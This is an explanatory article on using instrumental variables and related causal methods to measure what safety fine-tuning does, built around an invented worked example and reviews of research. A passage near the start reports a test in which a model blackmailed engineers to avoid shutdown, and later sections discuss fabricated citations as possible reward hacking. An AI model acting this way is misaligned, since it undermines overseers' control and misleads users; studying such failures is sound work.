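# Instrumental variables for measuring what safety training does to a model when its training data were not chosen at random

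## The problem of confounded training data and how an instrument addresses it

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave safely. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is now a standard stage of development. Its two main forms are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns to give answers that score well on a measure of what people prefer.

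Developers choose safety data based on how a model behaves, rather than at random. They find what worries them and train against it, so the models with the most safety training may be the ones that needed it most. Comparing how often models with and without some set of safety data carry out harmful requests therefore mixes the effect of the training with the reasons for giving it.

One way to address confounding is to use an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is a source of variation that changes the training a model gets and affects the model's behaviour in no other way. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) traces the method to econometrics in the 1920s, where researchers had to study people and firms that chose their own circumstances. No published study appears to have used an instrument to estimate the effect of a safety fine-tuning step, so the main worked example below is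 invented. Its reasoning comes from studies of vaccines, schooling and military service.

### How developers choose safety data

Developers choose much of their safety data based on red-teaming, which means attacking a model with adversarial requests to find out where it misbehaves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as common practice before release. Some red teams look for any harmful behaviour, while others look for particular risks, such as those to national security. Developers can therefore add safety data on a topic because the model failed on it, or simply because someone at the company thinks it dangerous. They often keep the details private, so an outside researcher usually cannot see why a model was trained on particular data.

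A model's failures can determine its training data entirely automatically. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks a model in rounds and keeps an attack for training only if the model's answer was unsafe. The system then searches for a training recipe that suits that model and those attacks. Two models that go through this process end up with different training data because they behaved differently beforehand.

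*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which people at Anthropic chose training data in response to a failure. Tests during the training of the Claude 4 family found several problems, including that a model in a fictional dilemma would sometimes blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic concluded that its safety training needed work. Among other changes, it generated tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the failed test and trained two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on them. Comparing those two with other Claude models means comparing models that got the data because of an earlier failure with models that did not, and Anthropic was also changing other parts of its training over the same period. Automated research can also start from known failures. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had devised training fixes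 for ten alignment failures, all known before the work began.

Developers do not always add data for the most common failures, though. *StepSafe* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), added 512 records of unsafe conduct to its training data, each with a harmless counterpart. These mainly covered violations that the recorded agents rarely committed. The share of failures in responding to incidents, for instance, rose 3.2-fold. A comparison across types of violation could then err in the opposite direction, since the types that the new data increased most were rare to begin with. The direction of the error depends on the developer's rule for choosing data, which an outsider may not know.

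A developer can avoid this confounding by fine-tuning copies of one model on different data. Kutasov and colleagues did this and found that training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced one model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. Where such an experiment is affordable, it is better than any instrument. But it does not help someone who has only records of past training, and its results cover only the starting models the developer chose to copy.

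### The naive comparison

A confounder here is something that influences both which training a model gets and how it behaves. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with airline tickets. The holiday season is a confounder because it raises both prices and sales, so a naive analyst might conclude that higher prices increase sales.

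Suppose a company has carried out 1,000 training runs, each of which produced one model. Half the runs started from risky base models and half from calm ones. A model from a risky base carries out 40% of the harmful requests in a test if trained without the company's safety set and 20% if trained with it. For a model from a calm base, the figures are 10% and 5%. The engineers can partly tell which bases are risky, and they use the safety set more often on those. The company's job scheduler also flags half of the runs at random. The flag makes the safety set easier to include, for example by reserving computing time for it.

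| | Risky bases | Calm bases | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests carried out, without the safety set | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Harmful requests carried out, with the safety set | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Runs using the safety set, flag off | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Runs using the safety set, flag on | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Average harm rate, flag off | 28% | 9.5% | 18.75% |
| Average harm rate, flag on | 22% | 7.5% | 14.75% |

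In the top two rows, the set lowers harm by 20 points in a risky run and by 5 points in a calm one, so the true average effect is a reduction of 12.5 points.

An analyst who sees only which runs used the set and how each finished model behaved gets a very different answer. Of the 1,000 runs, 525 used the set (375 risky and 150 calm), and their average harm rate is 15.7%. The other 475 (125 risky and 350 calm) average 17.9%. From this naive comparison, the analyst would estimate that the safety set reduces the harm rate by about 2.2 points.

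The naive comparison hides most of the effect because the two groups differed from the start. Without the safety set, the 525 trained runs would have averaged 31.4%, which is 13.5 points worse than the untrained runs. Training lowered their rate by 15.7 points, so the naive comparison shows a drop of only 2.2 points. If the engineers had given the set to every risky run and to no calm one, the trained runs would have averaged 20% and the untrained runs 10%, and the safety data would have appeared to double the harm.

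If the analyst could see which base models were risky, they could remove the confounding by comparing risky runs with risky runs and calm runs with calm runs, which recovers 20 and 5 exactly. An instrument is useful when the analyst can't observe the confounder, or has only a rough measure of it and suspects that the engineers knew more.

### What makes the flag an instrument

In the airline example, Wu and colleagues use the cost of fuel, which affects ticket prices but is unrelated to whether people are on holiday. The scheduling flag serves the same purpose here. To count as an instrument, it has to meet three conditions, which *Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) lists under their usual names.

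Relevance is the condition that the instrument changes the training received. The flag meets this condition because it raises use of the safety set from 35% of runs to 70%, which anyone with the records can check. The difference, 0.35, is called the first stage. An instrument with a small first stage is called weak.

Independence requires the instrument to be unrelated to the confounders. Because the scheduler sets the flag at random, flagged and unflagged runs have the same mix of risky and calm bases, apart from chance differences.

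Exclusion is the condition that the instrument affects behaviour only through the training in question. Random assignment does not guarantee it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023), in *Canonical Research Designs IV*, illustrates this with the Vietnam War draft lottery, which researchers have used as an instrument for military service. The lottery numbers were random, but a man with a number that made conscription likely might stay in school or leave for Canada to avoid the draft, and either could change his later life even if he never served.

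The comparison also assumes that one run's flag does not affect other runs. If flagged runs took up the time of the staff who check safety data, unflagged runs would get less checking and the comparison would be biased. The assumption is plausible when runs are independent, but much less plausible when the units are examples within one run, because training on one example can change behaviour on others.

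### The Wald ratio

IZA World of Labor's *Using instrumental variables to establish causality* illustrates the arithmetic with an example from economics, a 1947 British law that raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15. The reform added 0.397 years of schooling for the average man and raised earnings by about 1.2%. If it affected earnings only by keeping boys in school, each extra year of schooling raised earnings by 0.012/0.397, or about 3%. This is the Wald ratio, the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the treatment.

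For the scheduling flag, write Z = 1 when the flag is on and Z = 0 when it is off, D = 1 when a run uses the safety set and D = 0 when it does not, and Y for the run's harm rate. The ratio is then

(average Y when Z = 1 − average Y when Z = 0) / (average D when Z = 1 − average D when Z = 0).

The safety set's effect varies from run to run, so the ratio has to be an average over some group of runs. Imbens and Angrist (1994) identified that group in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, and Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996) developed the result into a general framework in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*.

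Each run has two possible harm rates, Y(1) with the safety set and Y(0) without it. It also has two possible training decisions, D(1) if the flag is on and D(0) if it is off. Only one of each pair ever comes about, but together the two decisions sort the runs into four types. Always-takers use the set whatever the flag and never-takers go without it whatever the flag. Compliers use the set when the flag is on and do not use it otherwise. Defiers do the opposite. (Compliers comply with the flag. The word has nothing to do with whether the model complies with harmful requests.)

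Now imagine switching the flag from off to on for a single run. By exclusion, its harm rate can change only if its training changes, so the change equals

(Y(1) − Y(0)) × (D(1) − D(0)).

The last bracket is zero for always-takers and never-takers, so they drop out. It is 1 for compliers, for whom the change is the effect of the training, and −1 for defiers, for whom the effect enters with its sign reversed. Imbens and Angrist therefore add the no-defiers condition, which says that the instrument never moves a unit away from the training. The average change over all runs is then the share of compliers times the average effect among compliers. By the same reasoning, the average change in D, which is the first stage, is the share of compliers. Independence lets the analyst estimate both averages by comparing the flagged and unflagged runs. Dividing the first by the second cancels the share and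 leaves the average effect of the training among compliers only, which Imbens and Angrist named the local average treatment effect.

Without the no-defiers condition, the Wald ratio can be zero even when the safety set helps every run. Suppose the flag still raised use of the set among calm runs from 10% to 50%, but lowered it among risky runs from 60% to 50%, because reserving the computing time crowded some of them out. Calm runs would get safer by 2 points on average and risky runs more dangerous by 2 points, so the Wald ratio would be exactly zero. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a programme, with chance deciding which official each applicant meets. The stricter official may still accept some applicants whom the more lenient one would reject, and those applicants are defiers. A company that sent each run at random to one of two safety reviewers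 would have the same problem if one reviewer worried mainly about weapons and the other about self-harm.

### Who the compliers are

Suppose the flag never takes the safety set away from a run. Flagged runs have an average harm rate of 14.75% and unflagged runs 18.75%, a difference of −4 points. The first stage is 0.35, so the Wald ratio is −4/0.35 = −11.4 points. This is far closer to the true average of −12.5 than the naive estimate of −2.2, and the analyst does not need to know which bases were risky to calculate it.

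More runs would not close the remaining gap, because it comes from the mix of runs among the compliers and not from estimation error. Of the 500 risky runs, 60% are always-takers, 10% are never-takers and 30% are compliers, which gives 150 compliers. Of the 500 calm runs, 10% are always-takers, 50% are never-takers and 40% are compliers, which gives 200. Risky runs are therefore half of all runs but only about 43% of compliers. Weighting the two effects by these shares of compliers gives 0.43 × (−20) + 0.57 × (−5) = −11.4. The flag could change the training of fewer risky runs because most of them would have received the safety set anyway, so the runs that benefit most get less weight.

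An analyst cannot identify individual compliers, because a flagged run that used the set may have been an always-taker. But Goldsmith-Pinkham shows that an analyst can describe compliers as a group by any recorded trait. Dividing the first stage within a subgroup by the overall first stage gives the subgroup's share of compliers relative to its share of all runs. For risky runs this ratio is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, so they are somewhat under-represented among compliers. If the record included the size of each base model, the analyst could use the same method to check whether the compliers were mostly runs on small models.

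A different instrument would have different compliers and could give a different estimate without either estimate being wrong. In the work IZA World of Labor reviews, estimates of how much a year of schooling adds to earnings range from 4.8% with the father's education as the instrument to 14.0% with the father's wartime service.

Economists have argued over whether such an estimate is useful. Imbens quotes Angus Deaton, who wrote "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE", and replies that an instrument is a second-best tool for situations where nobody ran a proper experiment. He thinks researchers should report the effect for the group the data are informative about and admit that this group is not the whole population. How persuasive this is depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to make its safety set a little easier to include needs the effect on runs much like the compliers,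 and −11.4 is close to that. A regulator who wants to know what the set does across all models needs −12.5, which cannot be estimated from the flag. Without assumptions about how training affects always-takers and never-takers, the data do not even determine the sign of the average effect over all runs. By the method of bounds that Imbens describes, it could lie anywhere from −37 to +28 points. This interval is 65 points wide because the flag does not change whether the set is included in 65% of runs.

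The estimate also has sampling error. Under the usual large-sample formula, the ratio in this example has a standard error of about 2 points with 1,000 runs and about 6.5 points with 100. With only 100 runs, an effect of −11.4 points is hard to tell from zero. Complete training runs are expensive, and few developers will have hundreds of comparable ones.

Imbens reanalyzes a real experiment that had the same structure and the same problem. Researchers sent letters to randomly chosen physicians, urging them to vaccinate their patients against influenza. Among the 2,861 patients on record, 8.5% of both the vaccinated and the unvaccinated later went to hospital for flu-related reasons, so a simple comparison shows no benefit from the vaccine. The letter raised vaccination by 11.9 percentage points and lowered hospital visits by about 1.5 points. The Wald ratio is a reduction of 12.5 points among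 compliers, with a standard error of 9. This result is consistent with the patients most at risk having been the most likely to get the vaccine, but it is far from establishing that.

### When the flag has a second path

Suppose flagged runs also start later in the week and so use a newer version of the general training data, with some toxic text removed. This lowers harm by 1 point in every flagged run, whether or not it uses the safety set. Flagged runs then average 13.75%, and the difference between flagged and unflagged runs grows to −5 points. The Wald ratio becomes −5/0.35 = −14.3, so a direct effect of 1 point has added nearly 3 points to the size of the estimate.

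The general rule follows from two equations that van Kippersluis and Rietveld use. Let b be the effect of the training, f the first stage and h the direct effect of the instrument. Switching the instrument on changes the outcome by b × f through the training and by h directly, and dividing the sum by f gives

Wald ratio = b + h/f.

The bias is the direct effect divided by the first stage. Here it is −1/0.35, or about −2.9 points. The same direct effect produces a much larger bias when the instrument is weak. If the flag moved only 5% of runs, the bias would be −1/0.05, or −20 points. If the true effect among compliers stayed at −11.4, the estimate would then be −31.4, a larger reduction than the safety set achieves in any run. Collecting more runs would not reduce this bias.

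When the direct effect differs from run to run, the bias depends on its average and on how it is distributed across the compliance types. Goldsmith-Pinkham gives this version of the formula, which he credits to Angrist and colleagues, and concludes that a larger group of compliers reduces the bias. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld cite simulations suggesting that a strong instrument with a slight flaw may work better than a less flawed one that barely changes the treatment.

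The analyst can detect such a leak only sometimes. Imbens explains that, with a yes-or-no outcome, the conditions for an instrument imply a few inequalities that the data might break. For example, switching the flag on cannot raise the proportion of cases in which a run both lacks the safety set and carries out a given harmful request, because the flag only removes runs from the group without the set. In the invented example, this proportion falls from 12.5% to 4.2%, and the other inequalities also hold comfortably, so these checks would not detect the leak that biases the estimate to −14.3. The influenza data come closer to failing. Of the 1,389 patients whose physicians got no letter, 30 (2.16%) were both vaccinated and in hospital, against 31 of the 1,472 (2.11%) whose physicians got one. The letter should not have lowered that share. The difference is well within chance, but it is consistent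 with Imbens's concern that the letter also led some physicians to advise patients to avoid exposure.

Van Kippersluis and Rietveld recommend looking for a group whose treatment the instrument cannot change. In one of their examples, genetic variants serve as instruments for prostate cancer. Women cannot get the disease, so if the variants are related to women's health, they must act by some other route. For the scheduling flag, the company might have a class of runs for which the safety set is compulsory. Flagged and unflagged runs in that class should show the same harm rates unless the flag affects harm directly. If the flagged runs come out 1 point lower, that difference of −1 estimates the direct effect, and the analyst can subtract it from −5 before dividing. The correction works only if the direct effect is as large in the compulsory class as everywhere else. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld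 use the result to see how sensitive an estimate is and warn against relying on the corrected number itself.

### Three causal questions

The figures −2.2 and −12.5 are both correct, but they measure different things. The first is an association, the difference in harm rates between runs that used the safety set and runs that did not. It is the right number for someone who must guess which of two finished models is more dangerous and knows only how they were trained. The second is the average effect of an intervention, the change in harm rate to expect if the company went from using the set on no runs to using it on every run. The Wald ratio also estimates the average effect of using the set, but only for compliers.

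A counterfactual is what a single unit's outcome would have been under different training, given what was observed. For example, suppose a model trained from a risky base with the safety set included has carried out a particular harmful request. The counterfactual is whether that same model would have refused if the company had left the safety set out.

Average effects do not show whether a particular trained model carries out a request because of its safety training. Suppose that, of 100 such models, 40 would carry out a request without the safety set and 20 would with it. The training may have made 20 of the 40 refuse and left the other models unchanged, in which case any trained model that carries out the request would have done so anyway. Or it may have made all 40 refuse and caused 20 models that would have refused to comply, in which case every trained model that carries out the request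 does so because of its safety training. Both possibilities produce the same totals, and since each run has only one training history, no number of runs and no instrument can distinguish between them without a further assumption.

Researchers use the word "monotonicity" for three different assumptions that they bring in at this point. The no-defiers condition requires training to be monotone in the instrument. It concerns only who gets trained, not what the training does. Rank invariance requires the outcome to be monotone in the hidden noise, so that units keep their order with and without the training. Imbens mentions a family of models built on a condition of this sort. Monotone response requires the outcome to be monotone in the training. Here that means safety training never makes any output less safe, which would rule out the story in which 20 models start to obey. A study can need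 more than one of these conditions. *A Binary IV Model for Persuasion* (Yu, 2024) assumes both no defiers and monotone response to work out how many people a campaign turned into voters, as opposed to those who would have voted or stayed at home regardless.

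## Comparing released models before and after post-training

Researchers outside the large developers usually study post-training by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. A base model has only been through pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the model into an assistant, including safety fine-tuning. Some developers release checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after post-training, so anyone can test both on the same questions.

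Comparing a base checkpoint with its post-trained version removes one source of confounding. In the invented example, trained and untrained runs differed from the start because the engineers used the safety set more often on risky bases. Here, both models share the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining cannot explain how they differ. The comparison measures the combined effect of post-training on that base, but it does not show which part of post-training was responsible.

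### A study of fabricated citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) carefully compared released models before and after post-training. Naboulsi measured how often the models invent references, rather than how often they obey harmful requests, and did not use an instrumental variable. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and statistical models before querying any language model.

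The main analysis covers twelve checkpoints in three series. Each series has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after further training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the final release. Two series start from Llama 3.1 models of different sizes and use the Tülu 3 training recipe, while the third, OLMo 2, has its own. Every checkpoint answered 900 questions in law, science and medicine under four prompts. One prompt contained only the question, another added a request for at least two citations, a third included a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than citing wrongly, and the last requested a long answer without mentioning sources. An answer counted as a fabrication if at least one of its citations was fake, and an answer with no citations counted as honest.

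After dropping answers that cited only works nobody could verify, Naboulsi had 42,845 and fitted this model to them:

fabricated ~ prompt × post-trained × question type + subject + (1 | family/model) + (1 | question)

This logistic regression models the odds of a fabrication, or the probability that one occurs divided by the probability that it does not. The multiplication signs let the effect of the prompt depend on whether the model is post-trained and on the type of question (about a famous work, an obscure one or one that does not exist). The terms in brackets give each model family, model and question its own baseline.

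The main result is the interaction between the prompt and post-training. A request for citations multiplied the odds by a factor 101.6 times as large in post-trained models as in base models (95% confidence interval 49 to 211). Naboulsi later added three checkpoints and refitted the statistical model.

| Estimated share of answers with a fake citation | Question only | Citations requested | Change |
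|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve checkpoints: base | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 points |
| Twelve checkpoints: post-trained | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 points |
| Fifteen checkpoints: base | 11.87% | 10.08% | −1.8 points |
| Fifteen checkpoints: post-trained | 35.16% | 74.91% | +39.8 points |

The odds ratio in the first fit is so large because the request multiplied the odds of a fabrication by about 5.4 in post-trained models and cut them to about a thirteenth in base models. In the second fit, the odds ratio fell to 6.75. Most of that drop comes from the base models, whose fabrication rate under the request is no longer close to zero. Near zero, small changes in percentage points are large changes in odds. The gap between the two groups' responses to the request fell only from 47.8 to 41.5 percentage points.

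The change among base models came from a single checkpoint. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B fabricated citations in 47.8% of answers to the plain question and 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much like a post-trained model. Naboulsi does not know why, but the model's pretraining may have included a good deal of text written in the style of an assistant. If so, a model labeled "base" can already have had some of the treatment, and the comparison understates what such training does. The other three base models rarely cite anything, so their low fabrication rates are not a sign of honesty. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, against 76.3% for the final release.

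A language model with web search classified most of the citations as real or fake. In a check against human labels, it identified 78% of the fakes, and about a fifth of the citations it labeled fake were real, so the rates in the table are rough. The interaction is more reliable, since it also appears under the scoring rules that Naboulsi set in advance and later corrected, with an odds ratio of 55.5.

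### What "post-trained" includes

The study's evidence about prompts is stronger than its evidence about training. Every checkpoint answered every question under every prompt, with its weights unchanged, so the study is a true experiment on prompts. Post-trained models fabricated 28 points more often when asked for citations than when asked only for a long answer, so the request for citations has an effect beyond making answers longer. But the 42,845 answers come from only twelve models and two training recipes. More questions would make the measurements of those models more precise, but would not show what a different recipe, or even another run of the same recipe, would do.

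Post-training usually combines examples of refusing harmful requests, examples of a preferred tone and format, and practice in following instructions, often with reinforcement learning as well. Any of these could change how a model cites. Naboulsi set out to test whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is supposed to measure) and concluded that this was possible but unproven. A model that has only learned to follow instructions will also produce citations on request, real or not. Distinguishing between these explanations would require changing the reward during training.

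Checkpoints from intermediate stages narrow the possibilities somewhat. Compared with the base model, the odds of a fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after both later stages, so most of the increase came before any preference training. But developers can put refusals, style and instructions into the same supervised stage. In that case no checkpoint has been trained on one without the others, and comparing checkpoints can't separate their effects.

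The label "post-trained" is not a valid instrument for safety data because it violates exclusion: the post-trained model also received all the other post-training, which can affect the outcome directly. Relevance holds perfectly, with a first stage of 1, since the post-trained model got the safety data and the base model did not. By the formula from the previous section, the bias is the direct effect divided by the first stage, so here it equals the full effect of the other training, including any way in which that training changes what the safety data do. If safety data lowered a harm rate by 10 points and instruction data raised it by 15, the comparison would give a harmful estimated effect for the safety data, a rise of 5 points.

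The contents of post-training also differ between developers and over time. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used records from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments to test how well models predict people's choices. Post-trained versions nearly always predicted worse than their base models. The gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models of the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. But fine-tuning on data from such experiments improved another model, Centaur, by 0.28, even on new tasks. The effect of post-training can therefore change sign with the data, and an average over released models mostly reflects what developers were doing at the time.

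### Treating the base model as a common cause

Nobody has tested a matching series of checkpoints for thousands of fine-tuned models. Comparing these models with one another brings back the confounding that a before-and-after comparison removes. Suppose one base model is good at both mathematics and following instructions, and another is bad at both. Scores on the two skills will be correlated across the models fine-tuned from them, even if improving one skill never affects the other.

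In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores on six tests. Three underlying dimensions account for about 97% of the variation in scores across the whole leaderboard, but pooling the models hid differences between base models. When the researchers repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight most common base models, five gave almost the same dimensions and the other three gave clearly different ones.

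Jin and colleagues then looked for causal structure within each base model. They first found three statistically independent sources of variation among its fine-tuned versions, then searched for one set of three capabilities, in a fixed order, that fitted all the bases at once. Each source had to feed directly into one capability, and each capability could depend only on those before it. The strength of the links could differ between bases, and the method uses these differences to recover an order that correlations in a single pooled table would not reveal. The resulting order is general problem-solving, instruction-following, then advanced mathematics. It fits four base models well (two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5), and the causal conclusions are limited to those four because a fifth did not follow the pattern and was left out.

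This structure assumes that the test scores are linear in the capabilities and the capabilities are linear in one another. It also assumes that the sources of variation are not normally distributed and are independent, apart from small departures that the method tolerates and measures. Independence is the hardest assumption to believe, because it implies that once the base model is fixed, nothing else raises two capabilities together. A team that wants a good assistant may well add instruction data and mathematics data at the same time. Both scores would then rise without either causing the other, and holding the base model fixed would not remove the correlation. The base models are also somewhat uncertain, because the leaderboard does not reliably record them and Jin and colleagues inferred them from model names, architecture and size.

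Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned several base models directly on instruction-following, which gives a partial check. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the instruction-following score from 36% to 55% and the mathematics score from 29% to 32%. The instruction-tuned versions on the leaderboard averaged 82% and 55%. The mathematics score rose by about 0.16 points for each point of instruction-following in the experiment, compared with 0.57 among the leaderboard models. For Llama-3-8B, the experiment raised instruction-following from 12% to 50% and left mathematics at 5%. Jin and colleagues interpret their results as support for a link from instruction-following to mathematics. The results are compatible with a modest link in the Qwen models, but unless the effect is far from linear, most of the mathematical gain in the released versions of Qwen2.5-14B came from something else in their training.

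### Adjusting for what the record contains

The base model is only one confounder, and a researcher who has the training data can try to adjust for others. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues made an early attempt in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022). They examined whether a model uses the meaning of a sentence when it fills in where Barack Obama was born, or just names the place that most often appears near "Barack Obama" in its training text. Retraining the model on altered text would test this directly but would be expensive, so they instead studied 32 models of an early type that fills in missing words, one of which they trained themselves. All 32 were trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, both of which the researchers could search.

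They drew a graph of what they believed caused what, and used it to choose which variables to hold fixed. The calculation is called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(X)) = the sum, over every value z, of P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here do(X) means setting X by intervention rather than observing it, and Z stands for the confounders. The formula gives the true average reduction of 12.5 points when applied to the safety set with the base model's riskiness as Z.

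Elazar and colleagues also made matched comparisons between the word that appeared most often with a name and the next most frequent word, keeping the name and phrasing the same. For the model BERT-base, they estimated that appearing most often with a name made a word 18.5 points more likely to be the model's answer. Some matches were loose because their method sorted counts into five bands. "Paris" with "France" (31,535 sentences) and "Paris" with "Germany" (3,042) both fell into the top band, so the method treated them as alike.

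Elazar and colleagues acknowledge a larger problem, which is that the method assumes the researcher has observed every variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. They call this assumption strong and untestable. The assumption is easier to defend in their study than for safety training, because their treatment is a word count in a public text, and nobody chose that count in response to the model's behavior.

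### When selection depends on unrecorded judgement

Engineers may choose safety data because of a worrying conversation, a colleague's hunch or an unrecorded early test. Suppose that in the invented example the company's records contain a risk label for each base model, and that the label is right for 80% of risky runs and 80% of calm ones. The engineers still acted on their own knowledge of the base models. Among runs labelled risky, those with the safety set have a harm rate 9.0 points lower than those without it. Among runs labelled calm, the difference is 1.7 points. Averaging the two gives an adjusted estimate of −5.4 points. The naive estimate was −2.2 and the true effect is −12.5, so adjusting for the label removes less than a third of the bias, and adding runs would make the estimate more precise without removing the rest.

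Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give a formula for how bad such an error can be. Their problem is a different one, predicting how a model will perform on text unlike its training data, but the reasoning carries over. They show that the bias from leaving variables out is at most

ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The data determine the last two terms, which measure how poorly the recorded variables predict the outcome and how much the two groups differ on those variables. The other three depend on variables that were not recorded. C_Y is how much the missing variables would improve predictions of the outcome, C_D is how much they would help explain which group a case belongs to, and ρ is how strongly those two contributions are correlated. If any of these three is zero, there is no bias. For safety data all three are likely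 to be substantial, because engineers look for signs of risk in order to act on them. An analyst cannot estimate them from the records, but can try out values, for instance by assuming that the missing judgement matters as much as the best recorded variable.

Recorded screening labels also do not capture everything that matters about the training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a model misaligned. The subject of the data is not a reliable guide either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several experiments in which harmless or unrelated data had the same effect. Two runs with identical labels may therefore differ in their training in ways that adjusting for those labels cannot remove.

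Controlling for more variables can make an estimate misleading. In the citation study, controlling for the number of citations cut the odds ratio in the fifteen-checkpoint fit from 6.75 to 2.28. The request for citations changes how many a model gives, so this control removes part of the effect under study. Naboulsi therefore warns against reading the lower figure as a direct effect.

An instrument is also a bad control for a different reason. If the analyst controls for the scheduling flag by comparing trained with untrained runs separately among flagged and unflagged runs, the average difference is −0.9 points, which is further from the truth than the naive −2.2. The flag was the only reason for using the safety set that was unrelated to risk. Once it is held fixed, the engineers' judgement accounts for more of the remaining differences in training, so the confounding gets worse.

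## Instruments proposed for the reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually measures what people prefer with a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would rate an answer. A few researchers have proposed using instruments at this stage. Most want to correct the reward model's scores rather than estimate the effect of a training step, but an instrument has to meet the same three conditions for either goal.

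### Confounding in preference data

Confounding arises here when something influences both which texts people rate and how they rate them. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives the example of people who use hate speech, who are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. A model trained on their ratings would learn that some hate speech is good writing. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists confounding by user characteristics as a persistent problem in learning from preferences. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues) adds topic and style as confounders. It shows that the bias also affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without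 a separate reward model.

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows that even weak confounding can affect what a model learns. On a question-and-answer site for academics, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions show a similar pattern, so the reason is probably that more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to every Monday answer and trained a small model on the result. After supervised fine-tuning, 13.7% of the model's answers contained "Happy", roughly the share of Monday answers in the data. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer had the higher score only 52% of the time, yet after DPO on pairs ranked by score, 21.2% of the model's answers contained "Happy".

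Testing on more data of the same kind may not reveal the problem. Loghmani also used records from the news site Upworthy, which had shown alternative headlines to random groups of readers. To imitate ordinary company records, Loghmani kept one headline from each test and trained models to predict its click rate. Best picking the winners of held-out randomized tests required much stronger regularization, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, than best predicting clicks on similar records. The records were still useful. The largest model trained on them scored 0.74 at picking winners, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.82 for one trained on the randomized comparisons. The second model also had nearly four times as many headlines, so confounding does not explain the whole gap.

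### The reward model as an instrument

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning as Debiasing*, call the reward model itself an instrument. Their causal graph has these arrows:

reward model → language model → output

pretraining data → language model, and pretraining data → prompt

prompt → language model, and prompt → output

The treatment is the language model's weights, and the outcome is the text the model produces. The confounders are the pretraining data and the prompt. In the main example, phrases such as "pretty sure" often appear near insults in the pretraining text, so a harmless prompt containing "99 percent sure" can lead the model to continue with an insult.

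The algorithm modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the original model and the model in training both write an answer, and the reward model scores them. The absolute difference between the two scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes a weight:

weight = |score of original answer − score of current answer|

The algorithm multiplies the usual PPO loss by this weight, so examples whose scores changed more count for more. Xia and colleagues reason that, with the pretraining data and prompt held fixed, a change in output caused by the reward model must reflect a causal effect of the language model. A fall in score counts as much as a rise, so a large weight does not mean that the new answer is better. Part of the weight is also due to chance, since two answers sampled from an unchanged model would usually differ in score.

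The method improved on PPO. In a test of toxic continuations with GPT-2, a small early language model, the average toxicity score was 0.117 before training, 0.083 after PPO and 0.049 with the weights. Two toxicity classifiers not used in training also gave the weighted version lower scores than PPO, 0.145 compared with 0.175 on one and 0.057 compared with 0.078 on the other. The improvement was smaller in some other tests. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the scores from two held-out detectors of biased news fell from 0.306 to 0.287 and from 0.227 to 0.222. These are averages of three runs.

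None of this requires the reward model to be an instrument. It could not have been one, because an instrument must vary and each experiment used a single reward model. That holds even though relevance seems easy to establish, since training on the reward changes the weights. One could instead compare training on the reward with no such training, but then the instrument and the treatment would be the same thing, and the comparison would be an ordinary experiment on copies of one model.

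Independence is harder to defend. Xia and colleagues require a reward model that inherits no biases from the pretraining data or prompts. Their reward models are classifiers trained on human labels of tweets, online speech and news. If confident phrases tend to appear near insults in online posts, a toxicity classifier trained on them can learn to penalize confidence itself. The classifier can pick up this association even if people label every post correctly, because the association is in the posts.

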